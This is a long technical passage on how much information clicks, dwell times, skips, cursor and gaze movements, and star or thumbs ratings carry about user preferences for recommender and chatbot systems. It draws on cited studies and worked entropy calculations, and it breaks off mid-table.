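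*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) matched 17,232 article clicks with a news site's logged recommendations. Even with six months of recommendation lists combined, only 14.37% of the clicks were on articles that the lists had offered to the reader. Most clicks came through headlines, category pages, the home page and similar routes. The logs record that a recommendation was available, but the reader may never have looked at it. She may even have read the same article by another route, and counting her non-click as a rejection would then treat an article she chose to read as one she didn't want.

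Whether a user clicks may also depend on how many items she has already seen. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) sorted impressions by how many ads the user had already seen. The click rate in the earliest quarter was almost three times the rate in the other three quarters combined. People who had clicked more in the past were also more likely to click on the next ad. A user may therefore ignore an ad because she has seen too many, or because she hardly ever clicks on any. An agent has to estimate these effects and the user's tastes from the same clicks.

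A non-click is more useful when the user probably looked at the result. Before clicking the third result, students in Phase I had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. They had looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. The main rule of Joachims and colleagues therefore counts unclicked results above a click and ignores those below it.

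A student's next search can also be informative. About 40% of the queries in Phase II got no clicks. If the student then rephrased the search and clicked on a result, Joachims and colleagues took that result to be better than the top result on the page she had abandoned. Judges who read the full pages agreed 85.4% of the time, which converts to 0.40 bits under the same assumptions as before. Ignoring a whole page of results and trying again seems at least as informative as clicking on one result and skipping another.

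### Three ways to stop after one click

In Shichao Ma's model in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, someone who opens the first search result and looks at nothing else may be satisfied or may have given up. The search engine orders items by a noisy estimate of their relevance. Inspecting an item takes some effort, and the user learns from it both how good that item is and how good the rest of the page is likely to be. She stops once her best option, which may be to leave the page for something else, exceeds her estimate of the page's quality by a certain margin. That margin shrinks as she goes down the list.

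If inspecting an item means opening it, a visit with one click can happen for three reasons:

- She trusts the ranking so much that she would have stopped after the first item however good or bad it was.
- She was willing to look further, but the first item was so good that she had no need to.
- The first item was so bad that she decided the rest of the page wasn't worth the effort.

In this model, a mediocre first item keeps the user looking, whereas in the usual models of clicks a better item always makes the user more likely to stop.

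The mix of reasons why users stop after a given number of clicks can change greatly, and the click count alone doesn't show it. With the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations and its simplified stopping rule, in which the user looks only one item ahead, about 15% of users stop after one item, and only 9% of those stop because it was bad. In this case, the user's alternative to the page has a value of −0.5, on a scale where her uncertainty about the page's average quality has a standard deviation of 1. If that value rises to 1, about 60% of users stop after one item, and 77% of those are giving up. An agent that interprets every one-click visit as satisfaction would be right 91% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second.

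The agent couldn't learn which case it is in from more visits of the same kind. A later purchase or booking would help, and so might the time she spends on the item.

The model also implies that a better ranking can leave a less informative log. Once the ranking is close enough to perfect, every user stops after the first item. The ranking still makes occasional mistakes, but nobody looks far enough down the page to reveal them. Because everyone looks equally far, how far they look has no entropy and carries no information. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* calls this a winner's curse. The proof covers only rankings that are already close to perfect, so it doesn't show that every improvement makes the log less informative. Still, an agent can't assume that better recommendations will leave its data as informative as before.

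The paper tests the model on about 1.4 million real sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The model learns which results are relevant from how far down the page people looked, and ignores their clicks. The paper compares it with a standard click model trained on the same sessions and result descriptions, with every unclicked result labelled as a negative. Both models' rankings are scored against separate expert grades for 6,985 queries, using DCG@10, which gives a ranking more credit for placing highly graded results near the top of the first ten.

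| Method | What it learns from | DCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ma's model | how far users looked | 9.10 |
| Click model | clicks and non-clicks | 7.60 |
| BM25 | words shared by query and page, no behaviour | 9.54 |

The gap between the first two is large, with a 95% interval of 1.38 to 1.63. It shows that the point where people stop looking is informative, and that a system can waste much of its data by treating every non-click as a rejection. Clicks themselves may still carry as much information as depth, since a click model that accounted for what people had seen might have done better.

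BM25, a standard formula for matching words, beat both without using any behaviour. The paper argues that expert grades may differ from what each user privately found relevant. That is fair, but it applies equally to the model's win over the click model. The test shows which method agrees best with experts, but not which one learns most about the people searching.

### What the order of several clicks adds

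When a user clicks on several items in a list, the order of her clicks may reveal more about her preferences than the clicks alone. Wei and Liu (2026), in *IncVNM*, use this order to learn how people feel about risk, for products with uncertain results such as investments and insurance. They assume that a user clicks first on the item that interests her most, then on the most interesting of the rest, and so on until nothing left interests her enough.

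Suppose a user opens the third item in a list of seven, then the first, then the fifth. Wei and Liu infer six comparisons: she prefers item 3 to item 1, item 1 to item 5, and item 5 to each of the four unopened items. In general, a list of n items yields n − 1 comparisons if she clicks on anything, and none if she doesn't.

Counting comparisons can overstate how much information clicks carry. A single click in a list of ten yields nine comparisons, but it is one choice among ten and carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Three clicked items can be ordered in only six ways, so knowing the order adds at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to knowing which three items the user opened.

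Whether the order of clicks carries nearly that much information depends on what the order means, and the evidence is discouraging. Joachims and colleagues tested the opposite of Wei and Liu's assumption, that later clicks go to better results because users know more by then. In Phase I, judges preferred the later-clicked result 67.2% of the time, which counts against Wei and Liu. In Phase II, the figure was 46.9% across all versions, no better than chance, and 28.6% on the reversed pages. The samples are small, but click order seems to mean different things on different pages. Joachims and colleagues suggest that people look around more before their first click on a badly ordered page, and so choose it more carefully.

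Judges who read the full pages preferred the later click 64.3% of the time, probably because some users opened a page with a promising summary, were disappointed, and went back for another. Picking an investment from a list may differ from looking up a fact, so the assumption in *IncVNM* could still be right for its own setting. But it needs testing there before anyone counts the extra comparisons as information.

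Wei and Liu allow for mistakes. Their system can overrule a comparison that conflicts with the rest of its evidence, with a smaller penalty when it currently rates the two products as nearly equal. This should help with accidental clicks and with products that are hard to tell apart, but it is less likely to help if users regularly click in an order that doesn't match their preferences.

A system can also use several clicks without relying on their order. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) tested this on the 16 students from Phase II. For each question, they took the results of the student's first query and moved everything she clicked on during the whole search to the top. By the judges' rankings, this improved the list in about 60% of cases and made it worse in about 10%. In most of the other cases the list stayed the same, because she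 had clicked on nothing or only on the top result. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that the new list is rarely the best possible one, because there may be better results that she never found.

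## How many bits skips and dwell times carry

After a click, the agent can also see how long the user stays. A duration can take many more values than a click, so it can carry more bits. If a user's dwell times fall equally often into eight bands, the band has an entropy of 3 bits. Recording tenths of a second instead of whole seconds adds about 3.3 bits of entropy, but those bits don't help the agent, because whether the user left after 41.3 or 41.4 seconds has nothing to do with what she thought of the article.

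What the agent is trying to learn also limits how many bits a dwell time can carry. A dwell time can carry at most 1 bit about whether she was glad she opened the item, and at most 2.3 bits about her satisfaction on a five-point scale if all five points are equally likely.

How close a duration comes to either ceiling depends on how much of its variation reflects value. Most visits are short and a few are very long, so researchers often work with the logarithm of dwell time. Suppose that value and log dwell time both follow bell curves with a straight-line relationship between them, and that value accounts for a share R² of the variation in log dwell time. Then

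I(value; dwell time) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²))

A visit carries 1 bit if value accounts for 75% of the variation, 0.076 bits if it accounts for 10%, and 0.037 bits if it accounts for 5%.

### What else makes a visit long

Some visits are long because the article is long, or because the reader is slow or gets interrupted. *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* (2020) gives the example of two people who opened the same story about Kyoto's Gion neighbourhood. One stayed for 1,320 seconds and the other for 59.

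The paper corrects for this by dividing the article's length by the dwell time to get a reading speed, then dividing that by the reader's average speed to get a personalized reading speed. The first reader averaged 1.19 units of text per second and the second averaged 13.82. Relative to their usual speeds, the first reader went through the Kyoto story about half as fast as the second, although their raw dwell times differ by a factor of 22.

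No such correction accounts for interruptions. Twenty-two minutes is a long time to spend on a news story, and the first reader may have left the page open. If he does that often, his low average speed partly reflects how long he leaves pages open.

Correcting dwell time for article length and the reader's usual speed can roughly triple the information it carries about value. Suppose article length accounts for 35% of the variation in log dwell time, the reader's usual speed for 30%, interruptions and other circumstances for 30%, and value for 5%, and that the four are unrelated. The raw dwell time then carries 0.037 bits about value. If the agent removes the effects of length and usual speed, value accounts for one-seventh of the remaining variation, and the corrected time carries 0.11 bits. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the correction uses additional data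 from the article's length and the reader's history.

### Estimating the bits from a sample of answers

To replace these invented shares with real ones, the platform has to ask users whether they were glad they opened an item. It asks this after randomly chosen visits and groups the answers into bands of dwell time. Bands that widen as the times get longer work well, since the difference between 5 and 10 seconds probably matters more than the difference between 305 and 310.

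The counts below are invented.

| Dwell time | Glad | Not glad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 30 to 120 seconds | 80 | 55 | 135 |
| Over 120 seconds | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Before looking at dwell time, the uncertainty about an answer is 1 bit. Within each band, the entropy of the answers is 0.918, 0.994, 0.975 and 0.998 bits, from the shortest band to the longest. The estimated information is

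1 − (60 × 0.918 + 110 × 0.994 + 135 × 0.975 + 95 × 0.998)/400 = 0.023 bits

This figure is too high on average, because random differences between the bands look like information. Even if dwell time and satisfaction had no connection at all, a table with r rows and c columns, filled with N answers, would show about

(r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

With four bands and 400 answers, chance alone would produce 3/(2 × 400 × 0.693) = 0.005 bits, so the corrected estimate is about 0.017 bits. With 20 bands, chance would produce about 0.034 bits, more than the original estimate. With four bands but only 100 answers, it would produce 0.022 bits.

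The formula is approximate and becomes unreliable when many cells contain only a few answers. A good check is to shuffle the answers among the visits and recalculate, a thousand times over. The average of the shuffled results shows how much of the apparent information comes from chance.

If the platform records only whether a visit lasted at least 30 seconds, the corrected estimate from the same table falls to 0.015 bits. In this example, that single threshold keeps most of the information, even though only 57% of the visits that pass it were satisfying.

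The result could be biased if satisfied users are more willing to answer. It also applies only to opened items, so at a click rate of 4%, dwell time adds only 0.0007 bits per impression. Finally, the table pools everyone's visits. If people stay longer on an article because it is well written, dwell time reflects the article's quality, but not necessarily any one reader's taste. Estimating what the agent learns about one person requires comparing different people's reactions to the same item.

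### What readers said about articles they had opened

The best-known dwell-time threshold comes from web search, where a click is treated as satisfied if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces this practice to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues. In 2014, Kim, Hassan and colleagues predicted searchers' satisfaction from dwell time together with the topic of the page. A fixed threshold is hard to defend because, as *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) points out, the right number of seconds varies with a page's topic, readability and length.

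In a laboratory study of people reading news on mobile devices, *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) measured each reader's preference before reading, after reading and at the end of the task. Clicks did not match preferences well, and preferences often changed from one stage to the next.

The 2019 study used the same three stages. Its 32 participants each browsed four lists of 15 articles, which produced 1,920 impressions and 631 clicks. They rated an article from 1 to 5 when they clicked on it and again when they left it. At the end of each list, they rated every article they had seen, in random order. Three experts had sorted the articles into high and low quality beforehand, and the researchers balanced the positions of the two kinds so that position bias couldn't explain the results.

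Lu and colleagues then tested how well each kind of behaviour predicted whether a participant liked a clicked article, meaning a final rating of 4 or 5. They report the AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen liked article above a randomly chosen one that was not liked. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column is this reference's own conversion to bits, which assumes that half of the articles were liked and that each measure follows two bell curves of equal width, one for liked articles and one for the rest.

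| Behaviour | AUC | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the article read | 0.64 | 0.044 |
| Dwell time | 0.62 | 0.034 |
| Number of scrolling intervals | 0.61 | 0.028 |
| Changes of scrolling direction | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| Time the headline was on screen | 0.58 | 0.014 |

An AUC of 0.62 means that liking accounts for about 5% of the variation in log dwell time under these assumptions. The bits in the table overlap heavily, so adding them would overstate the total. Reading speed had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, which supports the argument that speed needs to be corrected for each reader's habits. But *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* measures satisfaction by the corrected speed, so its better predictions don't show that readers were more satisfied.

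Some of the 0.034 bits reflect the article's quality rather than how much the reader liked it. Participants stayed longer on high-quality articles even after Lu and colleagues accounted for how much each participant liked them. Adding the experts' quality labels raised the AUC for dwell time to 0.65, but these labels are the same for every reader.

Dwell time corrects one serious error in clicks. Participants clicked on 36% of the low-quality articles and 31% of the high-quality ones. In a week of logs from the news service that supplied the articles, the click rates were 15% and 8%. Outside raters found the headlines of the low-quality articles more enticing. An agent that counted only clicks would learn to recommend the worse articles, but dwell time and the share of each article read were higher for the better ones.

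### Did users dislike half of what they clicked on?

Maghakian and colleagues write that users in laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening disliked half of the content they clicked on, but this claim is not well supported for either activity.

*Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, the news study, describes clicking on an item and then finding it unwanted as very common, but its abstract doesn't give a share. The 2019 study's published averages can be used to check whether half is plausible. They imply that participants gave clicked articles an average of between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5 immediately after reading. If they had given half of the articles a 2 or lower, the other half would have needed an average of about 4.7 or more, which is unlikely. By the end of the list, the average had fallen to about 3, assuming those ratings cover the same articles, which makes half much easier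 to believe. Half is also easier to believe if a neutral 3 counts as a dislike, as it does in Lu and colleagues' own analysis.

The music study, *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations* (Wen, Yang and Estrin, 2019), uses samples of logged behaviour from two public datasets, one of Spotify sessions and one of short videos from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Wen and colleagues count a completed item as positive, a skipped item as negative and an unclicked item as missing. In data like these, the share of songs that users "disliked" is the share they skipped, and a skip may not mean dislike.

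### What a skip means

Skips look promising as a signal because they are hard to predict. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) describes 160 million Spotify listening sessions of 10 to 20 tracks each. Listeners played only 34% to 35% of the tracks without skipping, so whether a track is skipped has an entropy of about 0.93 bits, almost four times the most that an impression with a 4% click rate can carry. The dataset also records whether the listener heard very little of each track, a little, most or all of it, and these four grades could carry up to 2 bits per play.

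A listener may skip a song because she dislikes it, because it doesn't suit the moment, or because she has already heard it twice today. The log records the same skip in all three cases, but an agent should stop playing the song in the first, save it for a more suitable moment in the second, and wait before playing it again in the third.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a listener would value half of the songs in a mix, and that she skips 60% of those and 70% of the others. Her skip rate is 65%, close to Spotify's, but each play carries only 0.008 bits about whether she values the song. A second listener would also value half of the songs, but skips 50% of those and 80% of the others. Her skip rate is also 65%, but each play carries 0.073 bits, nine times as much. An agent can't use skip rates alone to distinguish the two listeners, so it needs other evidence of which songs they value.

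Letting a song play to the end is ambiguous too. Brost and colleagues found that listeners were least likely to skip a track when it started because the previous one had finished, less likely even than when they had chosen the track themselves. They suggest that many of these listeners are just letting the music run, and they mention sleep playlists as a possible extreme case, since someone who is asleep can't skip a song.

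Skips in the same session are also correlated. A listener who has just skipped several songs is more likely to skip the next, perhaps because she is looking for something in particular. Ten skips in a row may therefore reveal only her mood, not her opinion of each song. The additivity rule doesn't apply here, because her mood affects all ten skips. Comparing a song she skipped with one she played in the same session removes some of the effect of her mood, much as comparing results on the same page helps with clicks.

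Even an informative skip can mislead an agent, because mutual information doesn't show whether a skip means the user liked or disliked the song. If a user skipped only songs she loved, her skips would carry as many bits as if she skipped only songs she hated. Maghakian and colleagues ran into this problem with a system that starts with no fixed meanings for users' reactions. The system predicts from a reaction which item the user was shown. If the reaction makes an item more than twice as likely as before, it is counted as a sign that the user felt strongly about that item.

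Their simplest version treated every strong reaction as approval. On data from an image recommendation service, it produced about 34% more dislikes than the service's existing method, with a 95% interval of 14% to 56%. A second version allowed for dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction and indifference, and used the dislike button to recognize some negative reactions. The likes and dislikes it received weren't clearly different from those of the existing method. The agent therefore needs some feedback that it already knows is positive or negative, even if that feedback is rare.

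### Long stays and the length of videos

A long stay can mean interest, confusion or compulsion. In the 2019 news study, participants read low-quality articles more slowly but left them earlier, so extra seconds per paragraph may mean that the writing is hard to follow. Compulsion is harder to detect, because the user behaves as if she were enjoying herself. In the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulsive viewing makes a session both longer and worse.

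Asking people right after a visit doesn't fully solve this. On the topics participants were most interested in, low-quality articles averaged a rating of 3.5 at the click, 3.0 after reading and 2.5 at the end of the list. Lu and colleagues found that dwell time was most closely related to the rating after reading. An agent that calibrates dwell time against ratings collected right after reading may be learning to predict an opinion that the user soon revises.

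Ranking videos by seconds watched favours long ones, because nobody can watch a 15-second clip for eight minutes without replaying it. The usual corrections are to divide the time watched by the video's length, or to compare it with the time other viewers spend on that video or on videos of similar length. In the following invented example, each measure ranks a different video first.

| Video | Length | She watches | Share watched | Typical viewer watches | Compared with typical |
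|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 100% | 14 seconds | 1.1 times |
| Song | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 75% | 1.5 minutes | 2 times |
| Lecture | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 20% | 6 minutes | 1.3 times |

The lecture ranks higher by seconds watched and the joke by share watched, but almost everyone finishes a very short clip because it takes so little commitment. The ByteDance videos in Wen and colleagues' data last 10 seconds on average, so a viewer might reach the end before deciding whether she likes one. Completion also doesn't show how much more she would have watched, so a pleasant clip and a wonderful one can leave identical records.

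Comparing her with a typical viewer puts the song first, and this is probably the best of the three measures for learning about her. It removes differences in length and differences in quality that affect everyone, but it can also remove information the agent wants. If she prefers long lectures to short jokes, a comparison only among videos of similar length will never show it. The agent would have to learn this from the lengths she chooses when she has a real choice.

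### Mouse and eye movements with chatbots

Chatbot users rarely click on links, so the agent has fewer of the usual signals. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether mouse and eye movements could take their place. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to question chatbots about topics of their choice. After removing those with poor data, 59 remained. In one part of the study, workers saw two chatbots' answers side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

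A program trained on 695 of these comparisons predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time. Programs given only the text did so about 55% of the time. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all of the comparisons, including those they later used to test the program. When the program used every measurement, its accuracy was 61%. Under the same assumptions as for the comparisons between search results, 64% accuracy corresponds to 0.06 bits per comparison and 61% to 0.03. The 0.03 bits is close to the estimate for dwell time in the news study, and it includes whatever the program learned from the lengths of the question and the answers.

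The mouse was more useful than the webcam. Removing the mouse data from the selected measurements lowered accuracy to 61%, while removing the gaze data lowered it to 63%. For long answers, workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so the mouse position tracked their gaze. For short answers, mouse position and gaze were only weakly related, and the program relied more on gaze. Mouse data might therefore be much less useful in an app with bigger text boxes.

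Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models. With mouse data but no gaze data, the training improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. With both, the improvement was only 0.19, which suggests the webcam gaze data added noise.

The signal is probably weaker in everyday use than in this experiment. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds with the chatbots on each topic, and they knew they would have to judge the answers, which gave them a reason to read both. Some measurements also cover the time when workers were entering their preferences, so movements towards the answer they had already picked may have helped the program. Most chatbots show one answer at a time. When workers compared a new answer with the previous one, accuracy was 63%, based on only 248 comparisons. Workers also gave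 their preferences immediately, so the study doesn't measure whether an answer turned out to be correct or useful later.

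## How many bits a thumbs-up or a star rating carries

A rating is a deliberate expression of opinion, unlike a click, a skip or a dwell time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can carry at most 1 bit and a five-star rating at most 2.3 bits, but both carry less in practice because people don't rate consistently.

### Rating the same film twice

The re-rating test that Kluver and colleagues proposed, introduced earlier, has four steps:

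1. Users rate a set of films.
2. Some time later, they rate the same films again on the same scale.
3. The researchers count how often each first rating goes with each second rating.
4. They calculate the mutual information between the two from that table.

The result is a lower limit on what one rating reveals about the preference.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that users give 100 films a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on two occasions. They like 43 films both times, dislike 43 both times, and change their rating of 14, seven in each direction. The ratings agree 86% of the time, so they share 1 − H(0.86) = 0.42 bits. A single rating carries more information than this about the preference, because noise in either rating lowers the agreement. If the preference is a plain yes or no and all ratings are equally error-prone, an error rate of 7.6% would produce 86% agreement. Each rating would then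 carry 0.61 bits about the preference, and the 0.42 bits found by comparing ratings would be about two-thirds of that.

### How memory inflates the figure

The test works only if the errors in the two ratings are independent and the preference stays the same. The first condition fails when users remember their earlier ratings. Suppose the users in the example remember half of their first ratings and repeat them. Agreement rises from 86% to 93%, and the shared information from 0.42 bits to 0.63. That is more than the 0.61 bits a rating carries, so the figure is no longer a lower limit. Someone who taps at random but remembers and repeats every tap would produce a full bit of shared information, although her ratings carry no information about what she likes.

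A predicted rating on the screen can have a similar effect. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that people tend to rate towards the prediction a recommender shows them, whether or not it is accurate. If a user sees the same prediction both times they rate an item, the two ratings will agree partly because of it.

A change of taste is a smaller problem. It makes the second rating less like the first, which lowers the information they share, but as long as the errors are still independent, the result is a valid lower limit on what the first rating revealed about her taste at the time. A longer gap between ratings is therefore usually safer because it gives people time to forget, though the estimate may be too low.

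### Estimates for three scales

The best test would randomly assign users to different scales and have them rate the same films twice. Kluver and colleagues hadn't run that experiment when they presented the method in 2012, and they said nobody else had either. Instead, they reanalysed data from Cosley and colleagues, who had studied how consistently people rate films on three scales.

| Scale | Bits per rating, at least | Most the scale could carry | Bits per second |
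|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (thumbs) | 0.423 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 6 points (−3 to +3, no zero) | 0.825 | 2.58 | |
| 10 points (five stars with halves) | 0.813 | 3.32 | 0.188 |

These estimates come from the slides of their conference talk. The published paper's abstract describes the same trade-off, that thumbs are quicker but give users less predictive value, without giving figures.

Going from a two-point scale to a six-point one nearly doubles the information, but going from six points to ten adds nothing. The drop from 0.825 to 0.813 bits probably doesn't mean much, since the slides give no margins of error. With a hypothetical 1,000 pairs of ratings, the correction for chance used earlier for dwell times would subtract 0.058 bits from the ten-point figure, 0.018 from the six-point one and almost nothing from the two-point one. The published paper cites two works on this bias, so the estimates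 may already be corrected for it.

### What a rating costs in time

Dividing bits per rating by bits per second shows how long Kluver and colleagues took each rating to last:

0.423 / 0.1082 = 3.91 seconds for two points

0.813 / 0.1878 = 4.33 seconds for ten points

The times come from an online survey reported in *Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011). In February 2010, 348 people rated films and the helpfulness of product reviews with a "like" button, thumbs, five stars and a 100-point slider.

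| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Items rated | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

The 3.91 seconds for thumbs matches exactly. The 4.33 seconds for a ten-point scale was probably interpolated rather than measured. The survey had no such scale, and a straight line between the times for five stars and the slider gives 4.33 seconds when the number of options is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

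On these figures, a ten-point rating takes 11% longer than a thumb rating and carries 92% more bits, so it supplies 74% more bits per second. They overstate the speed of both scales, because Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on a page by the number of items shown, but people didn't rate every item. Multiplying each rate by the share of items rated, using the five-star share for the ten-point scale, gives about 0.080 bits per second for thumbs and 0.130 for the ten-point scale, which reduces the ten-point scale's advantage to about 63%. The participants also earned points for speed, so people at home may well be slower.

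Bits per second matter most when a new user has to rate a long list of films from memory. An extra half-second is negligible after a two-hour film. The scale also makes less difference when people have to read something first. The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for product reviews, because reading the review took up most of the time.

People were also quicker to give extreme ratings. A three-star rating of a review took about 2.5 seconds longer than a one-star rating. Sparling and Sen suggest that a system could learn faster by asking about items the user loves or hates. But if the system already knows that she will love an item, her answer is predictable and carries few bits. The suggestion works best for items that she is likely to feel strongly about, when the system can't tell whether she will love or hate them.

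### Why finer scales stop helping

A finer scale records the user's answer more precisely, including the noise in it. Suppose that preference accounts for 80% of the variation in a user's ratings and noise for 20%, and that both follow bell curves. Even a slider with unlimited divisions would then carry only ½ log₂(1/0.2) = 1.16 bits about her preference. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down that split the ratings at the median would carry about 0.54 bits. Five stars can have an entropy of up to 2.3 bits, but anything beyond 1.16 bits comes from noise, such as her mood or a slip of the finger.

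Kluver and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated ratings. More options gave more bits up to a limit, and more noise lowered that limit. They saw the pattern again when they used a dataset of joke ratings to measure how many bits a recommender's predictions carried about users' ratings. The scale users had rated on limited how many bits the predictions could carry, and a ten-point scale did best.

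People may also ignore much of the scale. According to Sparling and Sen, YouTube replaced its five stars with thumbs because two, three and four stars made up only 5% of ratings. When 95% of ratings are either one or five stars, a rating has an entropy of at most 1.3 bits, and less if most ratings are five stars.

Noise also limits how accurate a recommender can appear. Researchers call this limit the magic barrier and estimate it by having people rate items repeatedly. According to *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), further improvement is pointless if a system's average error is already below the barrier, because the system is then fitting the users' inconsistency. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of the barrier more precise but doesn't lower the barrier.

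### How consistent people are

Noise varies a lot between people. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (2017) measured it by repeated rating and found that many people were quite certain of their ratings, while a smaller number were much less certain. An agent that knows which users are consistent can get more information from the same ratings. Suppose half of the users repeat their rating 95% of the time and the other half 77%, so that overall agreement is still 86%, as in the example above. Repeated ratings then share 0.71 bits in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The average is 0.47 bits, compared with 0.42 if the agent can't tell the groups apart.

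*Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (2013) found that people rate more consistently when the interface lets them compare an item with others they have already rated. The comparisons probably reduce noise, but some of the extra consistency could come from seeing the same examples each time. That would inflate the information shared between repeated ratings, just as remembering earlier ratings would.

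Opinions about chatbot answers seem to be less stable than opinions about films. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If either answer was equally likely to win, the two judgments share only 0.10 bits of information. If all judgments are also equally likely to be wrong, each one matches the person's stable preference 80% of the time and carries 0.28 bits about it, less than half of the 0.61 bits in the film example.

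People were much more consistent when their preference was strong. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, which converts to 0.17 bits. When they had called it slightly better, they did so 58.6% of the time, or 0.02 bits. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few people and comparisons, but it makes sense that slight preferences are close to coin flips.

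### More ratings or finer ones

A finer scale can get more information from each answer, but it can also put people off rating. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, analyze this trade-off for a company that has to choose one box of products for a whole group of customers. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down a number and isn't in bits. Using film ratings from MovieLens, they find that a five-point answer carries about 1.7 times as much Fisher information as a like or dislike. The five-point scale is therefore better as long as it reduces the number of completed questionnaires by less than about 40%.

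The 1.7 figure doesn't apply directly to a helper agent, because Hu and colleagues want to know the group's average opinion and treat each customer's departure from it as noise. For an agent serving one person, that departure is a large part of what there is to learn. Kluver and colleagues' estimates are closer to this purpose and lead to a similar result. A rating on a ten-point scale carries 1.92 times as many bits as one on a two-point scale, so the ten-point scale collects more information in total if it reduces the number of ratings by less than 48%.

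Real losses can be bigger than that. Hu and colleagues cite a Netflix test in which a thumbs prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star prompt. If a page could get either 10 star ratings or 30 thumbs, the stars would supply about 8 bits in total and the thumbs nearly 13, even if each star rating carries 0.81 bits.

Peska (2022), in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*, makes a stronger case for simple scales. He varied how fine the rating scale was and how likely users were assumed to be to rate items, then measured how well recommenders ranked items. Coarser ratings changed the results for some algorithms, but in most cases even a small drop in the number of ratings mattered more. This is hard to reconcile with a finer scale doubling the information per rating, unless the algorithms make little use of the finer distinctions.

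### Most users never rate

Users rarely give ratings, even with thumbs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating for every two users. If each thumb carried 0.42 bits, as for films, the average user supplied 0.23 bits in nine weeks. That is 0.0024 bits per turn, less than the 0.0034 bits per impression in the earlier click example.

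The feedback rate can be far higher when users are asked directly. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the researchers asked a small group for feedback on every completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. Study participants are more willing to respond than most customers, but the contrast suggests that low rates come partly from how a product prompts users for feedback.

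If ratings were only rare, that would just slow the agent's learning. A more serious problem is that users' decision to rate depends on their experience. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73% in November, and cautions that the people who rate are a self-selected group. A figure of 75% could mean that users are satisfied with 90% of answers and three times as likely to rate when dissatisfied, or that they are satisfied with only 50% and three times as likely to rate when satisfied. More ratings would make the 75% more precise without showing which of these is true.

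*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates cases where dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to rate an answer. In its data, 62.5% of answers were satisfactory, but only 14% of ratings would be positive if dissatisfied users were always ten times as likely to rate. It also cites evidence from deployed chatbots that users rate 0.5% to 5% of answers, and that the rate can differ 10- to 30-fold between groups of topics. An agent that learns only from ratings may therefore learn a lot about how its user likes her code but almost nothing about how she likes her travel advice.

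When a user's experience affects whether she rates an answer, the decision to rate carries information too. Suppose a user is satisfied with 90% of answers, and rates 1% of the answers that satisfy her and 3% of those that don't. If she rates an answer, the chance that she was satisfied falls from 90% to 75%, before the agent looks at which button she pressed. If she doesn't rate it, the chance rises only to 90.2%.

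### Learning from answers that users copy

Developers have started to look for signals that chatbot users give without being asked, such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with these signals. They contain no definite negatives, since a user can like an answer without copying it, and users are much more likely to act on some answers than on others. Users may copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

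Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also inclined to act:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
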